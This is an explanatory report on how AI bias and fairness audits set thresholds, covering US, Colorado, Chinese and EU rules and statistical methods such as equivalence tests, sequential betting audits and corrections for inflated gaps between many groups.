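New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires bias audits that report impact ratios but sets no minimum ratio. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has met its duties under this law, although applicants may be able to use that ratio as evidence in a claim under another law.

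The city's rules also cover tools that produce scores. To calculate each group's impact ratio, the auditor divides the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample by the highest such share among the groups. Using the median prevents an employer from choosing a convenient cut-off, but the ratio can be a poor guide to how the tool works in practice. Suppose scores for two groups follow bell curves with the same median, but the second group's scores are only 0.8 times as spread out. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer sets the cut-off for interviews so that 5% of the first group qualify, only 2% of the second group will, a ratio of 0.4.

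Readers can apply their own threshold only if employers publish their ratios. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because many may not use a covered tool, and the law largely lets employers decide whether their tool is covered. But an employer with a low ratio has an obvious reason to decide that it isn't, so a law that relies on disclosure needs someone to check which employers it covers.

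### Colorado: a gap that is both significant and large

In September 2023, Colorado's insurance regulator published a draft rule that combined two tests American courts weigh informally, the statistical significance of a gap and its size. The rule covered life insurers that use algorithms or outside consumer data to assess applicants. Insurers would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates across races after adjusting for factors such as age and tobacco use. If a gap was both statistically significant and at least 5 percentage points, the insurer would have to test which of its data sources caused it. For premiums, the size threshold was a 5% difference in price.

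These figures come from a draft. The rule Colorado adopted in the same period covers how life insurers govern and document their models, and sets no limit on the gap between groups.

The table applies the American tests and the Colorado approach to four sets of results. "Flag" means the result would prompt further inquiry. For simplicity, the significance test uses a 5% cut-off and does not adjust for other factors.

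| Favourable outcomes | Ratio below 0.8 | Significant difference | Significant and at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 and 2 of 10 | Flag | No flag | No flag |
| Boston drug tests, 99.7% and 98.7% | No flag | Flag | No flag |
| 900 of 1,000 and 800 of 1,000 | No flag | Flag | Flag |
| 300 of 1,000 and 200 of 1,000 | Flag | Flag | Flag |

The combined test does not flag small gaps in large samples or unreliable gaps in small ones, but it also misses some real disparities. It would not have flagged the Boston tests, because when a harm is rare, the gap in percentage points is small even if one group suffers it much more often. It is also less likely to flag insurers with few minority applicants. If an insurer approves 900 of 1,000 white applicants and 24 of 30 Black applicants, the gap is 10 points, but the p-value is about 0.08. The insurer avoids further testing because the evidence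 is thin, even though it has not shown that it treats the two groups alike.

### China: a minimum pass rate

China's standard for generative AI sets pass-rate thresholds instead of limiting the gap between groups. The country's national cybersecurity standards committee published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* in February 2024, and a national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The newer standard is recommended, as the prefix GB/T indicates, but it still matters because companies must assess the safety of many public AI services and register them with the authorities.

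The 2024 document lists 31 risks, nine of which concern discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief, sex, age and health. The others range from political content to trade secrets. A company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each type of discrimination. It then draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company must reach this figure separately when people check the answers, when software searches them for keywords, and when a classification model assesses them.

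The standard sets no separate pass mark for discrimination, so a model can score well overall despite failing many of the questions about it. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum of 50 on each type of discrimination, a sample of 1,000 will include about 25 on religious belief. A model that made no other mistakes could answer all 25 unacceptably and still score 97.5%. The nine types together would account for about 225 questions, and a model could fail 100 of those, or 44%, and still score 90% if it answered everything else acceptably. The standard also doesn't require a comparison between groups, so a model that gives polite but consistently worse advice to one group could pass.

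The document sets thresholds for refusals, which LangBiTe counts as passes. It requires two sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. In samples of at least 300 from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first and no more than 5% of the second. The second set includes questions about sex, age, ethnicity and similar subjects, so a model can't pass by declining to discuss them. Other testers could copy this simple safeguard without adopting China's view of which questions a model should refuse.

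### The European Union: no fixed number

EU equality law bans indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. The Race Equality Directive of 2000, for instance, covers an apparently neutral rule or practice that would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at "a particular disadvantage". The practice is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. The directive sets no minimum size for the disadvantage and leaves EU countries to decide whether statistics can be used to prove it.

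Judges sometimes disagree about how large a gap between groups must be to count in law. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, a difference of 8.5 points and a ratio of 0.89. The Court thought that these figures did not, on the face of it, show a considerably smaller percentage of women, but added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords found that the gap had lasted long enough to count, but accepted the government's justification for the rule. Under a four-fifths rule, the government would have won on the size of the gap, however long it had lasted, because the ratio was above 0.8.

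Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2021) reviewed European case law in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* and found no consistent threshold for illegal disparity. Courts decide case by case who should be compared with whom, how serious the harm is, and which evidence is relevant. The researchers regard this flexibility as a strength, because a gap that is tolerable in online advertising may be intolerable in medical care, and because new technology can disadvantage groups that no legislator had in mind. They argue that developers who build a fixed threshold into their software would be making a decision that belongs to judges.

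"Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated" calls for developers to produce statistics and proposes conditional demographic disparity as a common measure. It compares a group's share of rejected people with its share of accepted people, within categories that a court might consider relevant. Suppose a college has two departments. One accepts 56 of 80 men and 14 of 20 women, and the other accepts 4 of 20 men and 16 of 80 women. Overall, women make up 64% of rejected applicants and 33% of accepted ones, a disparity of about 30 points. Within each department, women make up the same share of rejected applicants as of accepted ones, so the conditional disparity is zero.

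A judge could look at both figures and ask whether it is right to separate the departments, since steering women towards the more selective one might itself be the problem. The measure doesn't resolve that question, and Wachter and colleagues set no pass mark for the measure. They intend it as a starting point for evidence that courts, regulators and companies can use.

The drawback is that a company has to release its product before any judge sees the figures. It can calculate the disparity, but it can't be sure whether a court will accept 8 points. Judges may differ even on the same data, as the two courts in *Seymour-Smith* did. A person who suspects discrimination faces the same uncertainty, usually with less money and no access to the company's data. An official screening figure could help both, as long as courts remained free to depart from it.

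The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the providers have defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. The Act does not set the numbers, so a provider could choose a maximum gap of 2 points or 20, but would have to explain why that limit was appropriate. Providers will also have to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps against them.

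## Chance errors and the burden of proof

A provider that sets a maximum gap of 2 points under the AI Act still has to decide what a measured gap of 1.8 points proves. With a few dozen tests, the true gap could easily be zero or 10 points. The verdict then depends on how the tester handles this uncertainty and whether a doubtful result counts for or against the system.

### Errors in a single pass rate

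Suppose a tester runs 60 independent tests and requires a pass rate of 90%, or 54 passes. The binomial formula gives the chance of exactly k passes in n tests for a system with a true pass rate of p:

P(k passes) = n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The chance of a favourable verdict is the sum of the probabilities of getting 54 to 60 passes. That chance is 18% for a system with a true pass rate of 85%, which should fail, and 61% for a system at exactly 90%. A system with a true rate of 95% should get a favourable verdict, and it misses out only 3% of the time.

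Raising the pass mark would again reduce false passes but increase false fails, whereas a 600-question test requiring 540 passes would make both errors rarer than one in 1,000. Retakes also make false passes more likely. If a company may retake the 60-question test with new questions whenever its system fails, the 85% system has a 64% chance of passing within five attempts.

Showing that a system's true pass rate is above a threshold takes much more evidence than scoring above it once. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 95%. A system at or below 95% must have no more than a 5% chance of passing overall. If the regulator allows no failures, the company needs 59 passes out of 59, because a system at exactly 95% has a 5.1% chance of passing 58 tests in a row (0.95^58) and a 4.8% chance of passing 59 (0.95^59). The company needs 93 tests if the regulator allows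 one failure and 124 if it allows two.

Good systems often fail this standard. One with a true pass rate of 99% has only a 55% chance of passing all 59 tests, and one with a true rate of 97% has a 17% chance. A small test set can't meet the standard even with a perfect score. The LangBiTe leaderboard required a 90% pass rate on religion, and showing that rate with 95% confidence takes at least 29 tests, all passed. LIST probably ran 15 religion tests, and a perfect score on those would only support a claim that the true rate is at least 82%.

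### Three rules for two groups

Now suppose a system passes 45 of 50 tests about group A and 42 of 50 tests about group B. The gap is 6 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval is:

6 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 50 + 0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 50), or about 6 ± 13 points

The true gap could therefore be anything from 7 points in favour of group B to 19 points in favour of group A. If the limit is 5 points, the verdict depends on the tester's rule:

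- A tester who compares the measured gap with the limit fails the system, because 6 is more than 5.
- A significance test gives a p-value of about 0.37, so it finds no difference between the groups. A tester who treats that as a pass approves the system.
- An equivalence test grants a pass only if the data rule out a gap of 5 points or more. They don't, so there is no proof of fairness.

These results are compatible because the rules assess different things. The first describes the outcomes of these 100 tests. The second measures how surprising those outcomes would be if the two true rates were equal, and the third measures how surprising they would be if the true rates were at least 5 points apart. With 50 tests per group, the outcomes would be unsurprising in either case.

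The table shows roughly how often each rule gives a favourable verdict to a system that treats the groups equally and to one with a true gap of 10 points.

| True pass rates | Tests per group | Measured gap within 5 points | No significant difference | Equivalence shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 50 | 60% | 95% | Under 1% |
| 90% and 80% | 50 | 22% | 70% | Under 1% |
| 90% and 90% | 620 | Over 99% | 95% | 80% |
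| 90% and 80% | 620 | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

With 620 tests per group, any of the rules would work reasonably well. With 50, the first rule wrongly fails the equal system 40% of the time, the second approves most systems with a 10-point gap, and the third approves almost no systems.

People often mistake the second rule for the third in fields well beyond fairness testing. Engineers who compress a language model to make it cheaper to run often claim that it performs as well as the original because they found no significant difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) objects that "with a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable", and instead requires the engineer to declare a margin in advance and show that the difference is smaller than that margin.

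### Who benefits from doubt

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands until the data contradict it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares this to a legal presumption. The auditor has to prove a violation if the null hypothesis is that the system complies, while the provider has to prove compliance if the null hypothesis is that it doesn't. New York City's Local Law 144 refers to "statistically significant" audits but doesn't specify the null hypothesis.

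Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, call the two approaches the optimist's and the pessimist's test. They apply them to a minimum accuracy for each group instead of a gap between groups. If m is the measured accuracy for a group of n people and c is the minimum, the rules are:

optimist: the group fails only if m + 1.64 × √(m(1 − m) ÷ n) < c

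pessimist: the group passes only if m − 1.64 × √(m(1 − m) ÷ n) > c

Suppose the minimum accuracy is 70%. A model that is right about 12 people in a group of 20 has a measured accuracy of 60%, but it passes the optimist's test because the upper bound is 78%. If the model is right about 16 of the 20, its measured accuracy is 80%, but it does not pass the pessimist's test because the lower bound is 65%. In a group of 1,000, a model with a measured accuracy of 60% would fail both tests, and one with 80% would pass both. The choice of test therefore matters most for small groups, which often include the people a fairness test is meant to protect.

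Small groups are also very common once a tester combines characteristics. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 possible groups in Europe from a short list of attributes such as ethnic background and nationality. Running 59 tests on each would take about 153,000 tests. An earlier proposal by Kearns and colleagues avoids this problem by multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population, which relaxes the limit for small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues show that with a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has essentially no protection, even if the model is wrong about every member.

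They also want a fairness measure that doesn't discourage data collection. A developer who suspects that a model serves a small group badly has little reason to test it further under the optimist's rule, because more data would make the problem easier to prove. Under the pessimist's rule, the same developer can't get a pass without more data.

The case for putting the burden of proof on the provider is stronger for language models than for hiring. A small employer can't produce 620 applicants from each group, but the developer of a chatbot can run another thousand prompts in minutes. The provider also usually has better access to the system than anyone who might challenge it. The case is weaker when each test needs a human reviewer or when delay is harmful, for example if the system would replace a more biased process.

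### How an equivalence test works

Equivalence testing comes from the regulation of medicines, where a manufacturer may have to show that two versions of a drug act alike. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, apply it to fairness audits of insurers and lenders because it makes the firm prove compliance. The usual method is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests", and has four steps:

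1. Before seeing the data, the tester sets a margin, here 5 points.
2. The tester writes down two claims to disprove. One is that group A's true pass rate is at least 5 points above group B's, and the other is that it is at least 5 points below.
3. The tester tests each claim separately at the 5% level.
4. The system passes only if the data contradict both claims.

An equivalent shortcut is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap and check that it lies entirely between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each one-sided test has a 5% error rate. The overall chance of a false pass is still at most 5%, since a true gap can't be both above +5 and below −5.

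Suppose a system passes 560 of 620 tests about group A and 553 of 620 about group B. The measured gap is 1.1 percentage points, and the 90% interval runs from −1.7 to +4.0, so the system meets the fairness threshold. In the example with 50 tests per group, the interval runs from about −5 to +17, so the system doesn't meet it.

The tester can calculate the number of tests needed for each group in advance:

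n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ margin²

The 1.645 sets the error level at 5%. The 1.282 gives each of the two tests a 90% chance of success when the groups' true rates are equal, so the power, which is the chance that both succeed, is about 80%. If both true rates are 90% and the margin is 5 points, n is 8.57 × 0.18 ÷ 0.0025, or about 620.

| Margin | Tests needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 150 |
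| 5 points | 620 |
| 2 points | 3,850 |
| 1 point | 15,400 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of tests needed. A small true gap also increases that number. If the true rates are 90% and 88%, the system is within the 5-point limit but needs about 1,340 tests per group for an 80% chance of passing. With fewer than about 195 tests per group, a system that scores 90% for both groups can't pass, even though its measured gap is zero.

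A tester with 620 tests per group has to measure a gap of about 2.2 points or less to conclude that the true gap is below 5. The margin is needed because, with so few tests, the measured gap can differ from the true one by chance, though companies may think it unfair because the published limit is 5. More tests would bring the largest acceptable measured gap closer to that limit.

The method depends on the margin, which statistics alone can't supply. *Relative Bias* (2025) derives one from how much a set of baseline language models vary, so the result shows whether a model is unusual, not whether its bias is tolerable. Another option is to give the tightest margin the data support and let readers decide whether it is acceptable, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in a study of what language models can report about their own workings. For a gap between groups, this margin is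 the measured gap plus 1.645 standard errors, or 4.0 points in the example with 620 tests and 17 points in the one with 50. The 4.0-point figure would satisfy a reader who accepts a gap of 5 points but not one who accepts only 3.

### Pass, fail and undecided

A company that can't prove its system is fair hasn't necessarily built an unfair one. Huang and Hooker therefore replace the two-way verdict with three outcomes: Pass, Fail and Insufficient Information. A simple version of such a rule uses the same 90% interval:

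| 90% interval for the gap | Verdict with a 5-point limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely within the limit | Pass | −1.7 to +4.0 |
| Entirely outside the limit | Fail | +7.6 to +14.3 |
| Partly within and partly outside | Undecided | −5 to +17 |

Adding an "undecided" outcome makes passes and fails more reliable. False passes and false fails each happen at most 5% of the time, whereas a rule that only compares the measured gap with the limit can be wrong half the time when the true gap is close to the limit. But if the true gap is exactly at the 5-point limit, about nine results in ten will be undecided, however many tests the company runs.

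The rule also needs a default for undecided systems. A regulator could keep them off the market until the company collects more data, or allow them for a limited period with monitoring. If undecided systems can be sold without conditions, the company again gets the benefit of the doubt, and a company that expects to fail has an incentive to run a test too small to be conclusive. The tester should also fix the number of extra tests in advance, because a company that keeps adding data until it passes will sometimes pass by luck.

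### Repeated prompts

All these calculations assume independent tests. Suppose a tester writes 50 templates and runs each one 20 times, for 1,000 answers. If the model always answers a given template in the same way, the extra 950 answers add nothing, and the tester has evidence from 50 questions. If the answers vary, the effective number of tests is somewhere in between:

effective tests = answers ÷ (1 + (repeats − 1) × correlation)

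If a test uses 50 templates with 20 repeats each, and answers to the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 95 independent ones. A pass rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about 6 points, but a tester who treated the answers as independent would report about 2. Repeats help if the tester only wants to know how consistently a model handles those 50 templates.

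The largest example of this problem is the audit in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026). It used sentences with a blank for a name, filled the blank with each of 984 politicians, 228 countries and 1,200 companies, and had language models classify the results. For example, a model might rate the credibility of a country whose "funding claims collapsed when partners requested verification". The sentence already determines the right label, so the name should make no difference. With about 1,000 templates per task, 16 models, three languages and four ways of wording the instructions, the audit produced about 1.9 billion data points.

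Elbouanani and colleagues averaged the answers for each name and then compared the averages. Testing each answer separately would have treated hundreds of thousands of answers about Sweden as separate pieces of evidence about Western countries. A comparison of male and female politicians therefore has a sample size of 984, although the politicians account for 784 million answers. Female politicians scored higher on average (0.075) than male politicians (−0.019).

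Averaging by name doesn't remove every form of dependence. Politicians from one party or companies in one industry may resemble each other, and every name appears in the same templates. The right unit of analysis also depends on the claim. For a claim about how language models in general treat women, the sample is 16 models, several of them closely related, rather than 984 politicians. *PowerBench* (2026) measures bias in how models respond to requests that would shift power between parties. Its unit is the model, so it runs its main tests on one bias figure for each of 24 models.

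Auditors of insurance prices can badly misjudge chance error. They usually estimate the price gap between groups with a regression that accounts for legitimate factors such as risk. Standard software calculates the margin of error as though each price contained random noise. But an insurer's algorithm gives the same customer the same price every time, so the only chance error comes from which customers are sampled. When Huang and Hooker corrected for this in data from 34 Illinois car insurers, some standard errors changed by a factor of up to 2.6.

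The correction mattered most for proxy discrimination, where a factor such as location stands in for race. An auditor can test for it by measuring how much the factor's estimated effect shifts when race is added to the regression. The usual formula flagged none of the 34 insurers, but the corrected formula showed a statistically significant shift at all of them, and at 16 the shift was also large enough to exceed the size threshold. Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration because they had prices by ZIP code, not by individual customer.

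Dependence can also help a tester, because bias tests often ask the same question about two groups and the answers can be compared question by question. Suppose 41 of 50 templates pass for both groups, 4 pass only for group A, 1 passes only for group B and 4 fail for both. The totals are still 45 and 42, but the 95% interval for the gap is now −3 to +15 percentage points instead of −7 to +19. Difficult templates no longer add noise, because they are difficult for both groups. If the two groups' verdicts differ on 10% of templates, an equivalence test with a 5-point margin needs about 340 templates, each used for both groups, instead of 620 separate tests per group.

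A tester can check the margin of error by making a comparison that should show no bias. *Lost in Translation* (2026) compares bias scores for English sentences with scores for their translations. It also rewords the sentences in English and uses the resulting gap in scores as a "noise floor". PowerBench similarly tests pairs of neutral countries, for which its directional bias figure should be zero. If a test finds a gap between women and men no larger than the gap between two wordings of the same question, the tester has little reason to attribute it to gender bias.

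### Trivial gaps in large samples

A language model can answer far more questions than an employer has applicants, so trivial gaps become statistically significant more easily. With a million independent tests per group, the difference between pass rates of 90.0% and 89.9% is statistically significant.

Yu, Choi and Kim (2025), in *Delving into Multilingual Ethical Bias*, ran into this when they tested whether a model refuses the same sensitive question in some languages and answers it in others. They used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions where the two languages gave different results:

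statistic = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is the number of questions that the model refused only in one language, and c is the number it refused only in the other. A statistic above about 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For the 50 templates above, the formula gives (4 − 1)² ÷ 5 = 1.8, which is not significant. With ten times as many templates and the same proportions, it gives 18, which is highly significant, although the gap is still 6 points. Yu and colleagues got much higher values when they pooled all 17 topics than for single topics, and attribute this to the larger number of questions. The higher pooled values therefore don't show that the model was more biased overall than on any one topic.

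It helps to report the size of a gap as well as its significance. Elbouanani and colleagues use Cohen's d, which divides a difference by the standard deviation, and treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. The difference between male and female politicians was large (d = 0.989). Newer Qwen models had slightly more bias than older ones of the same size, with a p-value below 0.01, but the difference was negligible (d = 0.054). Averaging by name did not prevent this, because about 2,400 names are still enough to make a tiny difference significant.

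The effect sizes need checking too. Elbouanani and colleagues conclude that training models to follow instructions reduces average bias from 0.432 to 0.346, and they report an effect size (d) of 0.086. That is negligible by their own standard. It also equals the difference between the two averages, so they may have reported the raw difference instead of an effect size.

When Resaro, an AI auditing firm, tested a tool that helps teachers in Singapore write student testimonials, it looked for gaps that were both statistically significant and meaningful, the same two conditions as in Colorado's draft rule. Requiring both avoids failing a system over a trivial gap, but it can pass a system because the evidence is weak. An equivalence test avoids both problems. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, gives an example from outside fairness. Four of the 12 models tested for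 equivalence did significantly better in one language, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, and all 12 passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin.

### Certified bounds on biased answers

Some researchers offer guarantees that extend beyond the prompts they tested. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) calculate a range for the probability that a model gives unbiased answers. They start with two prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as a man and a woman in the same profession. According to the summary in *Lumos* (2025), a later certification framework, the tester then draws a piece of text at random and adds it to the start of both prompts. The model answers each prompt, and an automatic detector classifies the pair of answers as biased or unbiased.

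Chaudhary and colleagues repeat this 50 times for each pair of prompts and calculate an exact 95% confidence interval. If all 50 results are unbiased, the interval runs from 93% to 100%. That was about the best average result for any model, and it would not prove compliance with a 95% threshold, although a perfect score on 72 draws would.

The certificate assumes that the tester draws each sample independently from a distribution written down in advance. It covers every prompt that the distribution could produce, including the vast majority that nobody tested, but these are all variations on one pair of prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues produced certificates for 250 pairs about gender and 48 about race, and averaged the bounds. The average carries no guarantee about other pairs. A certificate applies to real users only if their prompts follow the same distribution.

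The guarantee also depends on the detector's verdicts. The gender detector agreed with human judgments in 76% of cases, and refusals counted as unbiased. So even with a certificate of 93%, people might call noticeably fewer of the answers unbiased. Chaudhary and colleagues let the user choose a different detector, which would change what the certificate means but not the mathematics.

### Sequential auditing by betting

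An auditor would like to check a system's decisions as they arrive each day, but ordinary significance tests aren't designed for repeated checks. Ten separate checks at the 5% level would give a perfectly fair system a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this with an imaginary sceptic who bets that the system is unfair. The sceptic starts with one unit of money. In each round, the auditor takes one decision about each group, and the sceptic's money changes as follows:

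new money = old money × (1 + stake × (result for A − result for B))

If the sceptic stakes 20% of the money on group A, it grows by 20% when the system approves the applicant from group A and refuses the one from group B, shrinks by 20% when the system does the opposite, and stays the same when both applicants get the same decision. If the system treats the groups equally, the sceptic can't expect to profit, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20. An auditor who declares the system unfair at that point therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, however often they check.

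If the system approves 90% of group A and 80% of group B, a sceptic betting a constant stake of 0.2 would typically reach 20 units after about 200 rounds. Chugg and colleagues adjust the stake as results come in, so the sceptic doesn't need to know which group is worse off. In their experiments on credit, income and health insurance data, repeated significance tests without correction sometimes produced false alarms more than half the time. With correction, the tests were slower than betting in most cases.

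The method can also allow a gap up to a set limit. The sceptic splits the money between two bets, one in each direction, and subtracts the limit from the difference in each round. The waiting time then depends on how far the true gap exceeds the limit. With a 5-point limit, detecting a true gap of 6 points takes roughly four times as long as detecting one of 7.

The simplest version assumes that cases arrive at random from the population the auditor cares about. If they don't, the auditor has to know how likely each kind of case was to enter the sample. Suppose a region has a quarter of an insurer's customers but supplies half the audited cases. Each case from that region gets a weight of 0.5, and each of the others gets 1.5. If the auditor has to estimate the population shares, they also need to know how wrong the estimates could be, and larger possible errors delay the result. The method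 allows both the system and the population to change during the audit, but it can miss a gap that appears only briefly.

The null hypothesis in a betting test is that the system is fair, so the burden of proof falls on whoever claims it is unfair. A year without an alarm doesn't prove compliance, especially if few cases came in. An auditor could shift the burden by having the sceptic place two bets, one against a gap of 5 points or more in each direction, and passing the system only if both succeed. Chugg and colleagues test only for unfairness.

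### Bounds for many groups at once

An auditor who checks dozens of groups will find some large gaps by chance, so a separate 95% interval for each group is not enough. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) calculates bounds that hold for all the groups at once. It draws new random samples from the audit data, recalculates every group's result each time, and uses the variation to set the width of the bounds.

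They require 95% confidence that every bound is correct before certifying that the system performs adequately for a set of groups. When flagging groups that the system treats badly, they limit only the expected share of mistaken flags, because they consider a false flag "less consequential than false certification of fairness". In one example, they examined COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records for 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged groups whose members the software wrongly labelled high-risk at a rate more than 5 percentage points above average, and limited the expected share of wrong flags to 10%.

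This is a sensible way to divide the burden of proof, because a flag leads to further investigation, which can correct a mistake, while a certificate often ends the investigation. But if a group receives neither, the result is undecided, and this will often happen with small groups because their bounds are wide.

Cherian and Candès assume that the audit cases are independent draws from the population and that the developer did not use them to train the system. Their guarantee is approximate and becomes accurate only in large samples. Court records can come close to meeting these conditions if the sample covers the same kinds of defendants as the software will assess. A library of templates like LangBiTe's doesn't, because its questions were written by hand instead of drawn at random from a larger set. Error rates for such a library apply to a hypothetical population of similar questions.

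Resaro faced this difficulty in Singapore because teachers had not yet started using the testimonial tool. It built a sample of prompts from student profiles to represent the expected use, but acknowledged that teachers may use the tool differently. It advised repeating the audit as the underlying model and the students change.

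## Why the largest measured gap overstates the true gap

When a tester repeats an audit with more groups, the largest gap usually grows even if the system hasn't changed. Chance makes some groups' measured pass rates too high and others too low, and the largest gap is the difference between the highest and the lowest.

Suppose a system has a true pass rate of 90% for every group, and the tester runs 50 independent tests about each one. Each measured rate then has a standard error, or typical chance error, of √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 50), which is 4.2 percentage points. The true gap is zero, but a measured gap can't be negative. If group A comes out ahead in one run and group B in the next, the two errors don't cancel, because both runs show a gap. Each extra group also adds another chance of an unusually high or low result. For chance errors that follow a bell curve:

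expected gap = c × standard error

The multiplier c depends only on the number of groups. The last column of the table comes from the binomial formula.

| Groups | c | Expected gap | Chance of meeting a 5-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 5 points | 60% |
| 5 | 2.33 | 10 points | 9% |
| 10 | 3.08 | 13 points | 0.3% |
| 20 | 3.73 | 16 points | Under 0.01% |

A system that treats five groups identically would therefore fail a 5-point limit about nine times in ten. Running four times as many tests halves the expected gap, so with 200 tests per group that gap would still be about 5 points.

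The overstatement is largest for fair systems. If two groups have true pass rates of 90% and 80%, chance will rarely reverse their order, and the expected measured gap is about 10.5 points instead of 10. If both true rates are 90%, the expected measured gap is about 5 points instead of 0.

### One answer per group

LangBiTe has far fewer than 50 results per group when it checks numerical answers. As Morales and colleagues describe it, LangBiTe creates one prompt per group from each template. LangBiTe's *User Guide* lists a setting for retries after errors but none for the number of repetitions, so the spread seems to depend on a single answer per group, generated by default at a temperature of 1.

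Suppose a model's estimates of the chance of arrest average 12% for all five religions, but individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest answers is 2.33 × 2, or about 4.7 points. LIST's religion requirement presumably allows a gap of 2 points, and this model would stay within that limit only about 5% of the time.

The standard deviation of 2 points is an assumption. If it were 0.5, the expected gap would be 1.2 points and the model would usually pass. Before choosing delta, a tester should measure the actual standard deviation by asking about one religion many times.

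Adding more templates makes the pass rate more precise, but each template still has one answer per group and is still likely to fail. The same is true of the rewordings that MLA-BiTe produces, because Buscemi and colleagues turn each one into a separate template.

Repeating each prompt and averaging the answers divides the expected gap by the square root of the number of answers. With a standard deviation of 2 points, an even-handed model would need about 15 answers per religion to meet the 2-point limit 95% of the time, or 75 prompts per template instead of five. *Fairness Testing of Large Language Models in Role-Playing* (2024) describes a test that asks every question three times because answers vary. Its questions don't ask for numbers, but three answers per religion in the arrest example would still leave an expected gap of 2.7 points.

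A tester could instead set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the variation. The result would then describe the model's most likely answer, while people who use the model at a higher temperature get a range of answers.

### Correcting the estimate

Lum and colleagues show that chance inflates all the common measures of spread, not only the difference between the highest and lowest groups. For the variance, they give an exact formula:

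expected measured variance = true variance + average of the groups' squared standard errors

If every group has a true pass rate of 90% and is tested 50 times, sampling variance alone will make the measured variance between groups average 18 squared percentage points. The correction estimates the sampling variance and subtracts it from the measured variance. If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

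The four groups from the earlier example, with error rates of 4%, 5%, 6% and 9%, have a variance of 4.7 squared points. If each rate comes from 500 cases, the average squared standard error is about 1.1, and the corrected variance is about 3.5. If each rate comes from 100 cases, the average squared standard error is about 5.6, which is more than the measured variance, so the corrected variance is set to zero. With 100 cases per group, chance alone could easily produce these four rates.

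Lum and colleagues found no such formula for the difference between the highest and lowest rates, so they used simulations. They divided 5,000 imaginary people evenly into between five and 150 groups, set the groups' true rates at equal steps up to 90%, and ran each set-up 1,000 times. All six measures they tried were too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups, partly because dividing 5,000 people into more groups leaves fewer in each. Lum and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold for a few groups of very unequal size.

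The largest measured gap can mislead a company about where its problems are. For example, a company might check a spam filter across 15 age groups and 40 languages. If the filter is right 90% of the time for every group, and 5,000 people are split evenly among the ages and evenly among the languages, the largest measured gap is expected to be about 6 points by age and 12 by language. The company might then spend money on a language problem that doesn't exist.

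Computing Community Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) summarises a talk by Lum as showing that the increase in measured bias with more groups is "just statistical noise". That is true if the groups are equal, but a finer division can also reveal real differences that broad groups had hidden, so a tester shouldn't dismiss every increase.

The corrected variance still needs a confidence interval, and the usual method gives a badly wrong one. In a bootstrap, the kind of resampling that Cherian and Candès use, the analyst recalculates the variance hundreds of times, and the middle 95% of the answers form the interval. But the original results already contain chance error, and each new draw adds about as much again. For a group with a true rate of 80% and 50 cases, the squared standard error is 32 squared points in the original data and 63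 in the resampled data:

squared standard error after resampling = 2p(1 − p) ÷ n − p(1 − p) ÷ n²

Here p is the group's true rate and n is its number of cases. Subtracting the original error once therefore removes only about half of the error in each resampled variance. Lum and colleagues propose a "double correction" that subtracts the full amount.

They tested it on 5,000 imaginary people in 100 groups. The groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90. Their true rates were either all 80% or spread evenly from 10% to 90%. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true variance:

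| Groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal rates, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
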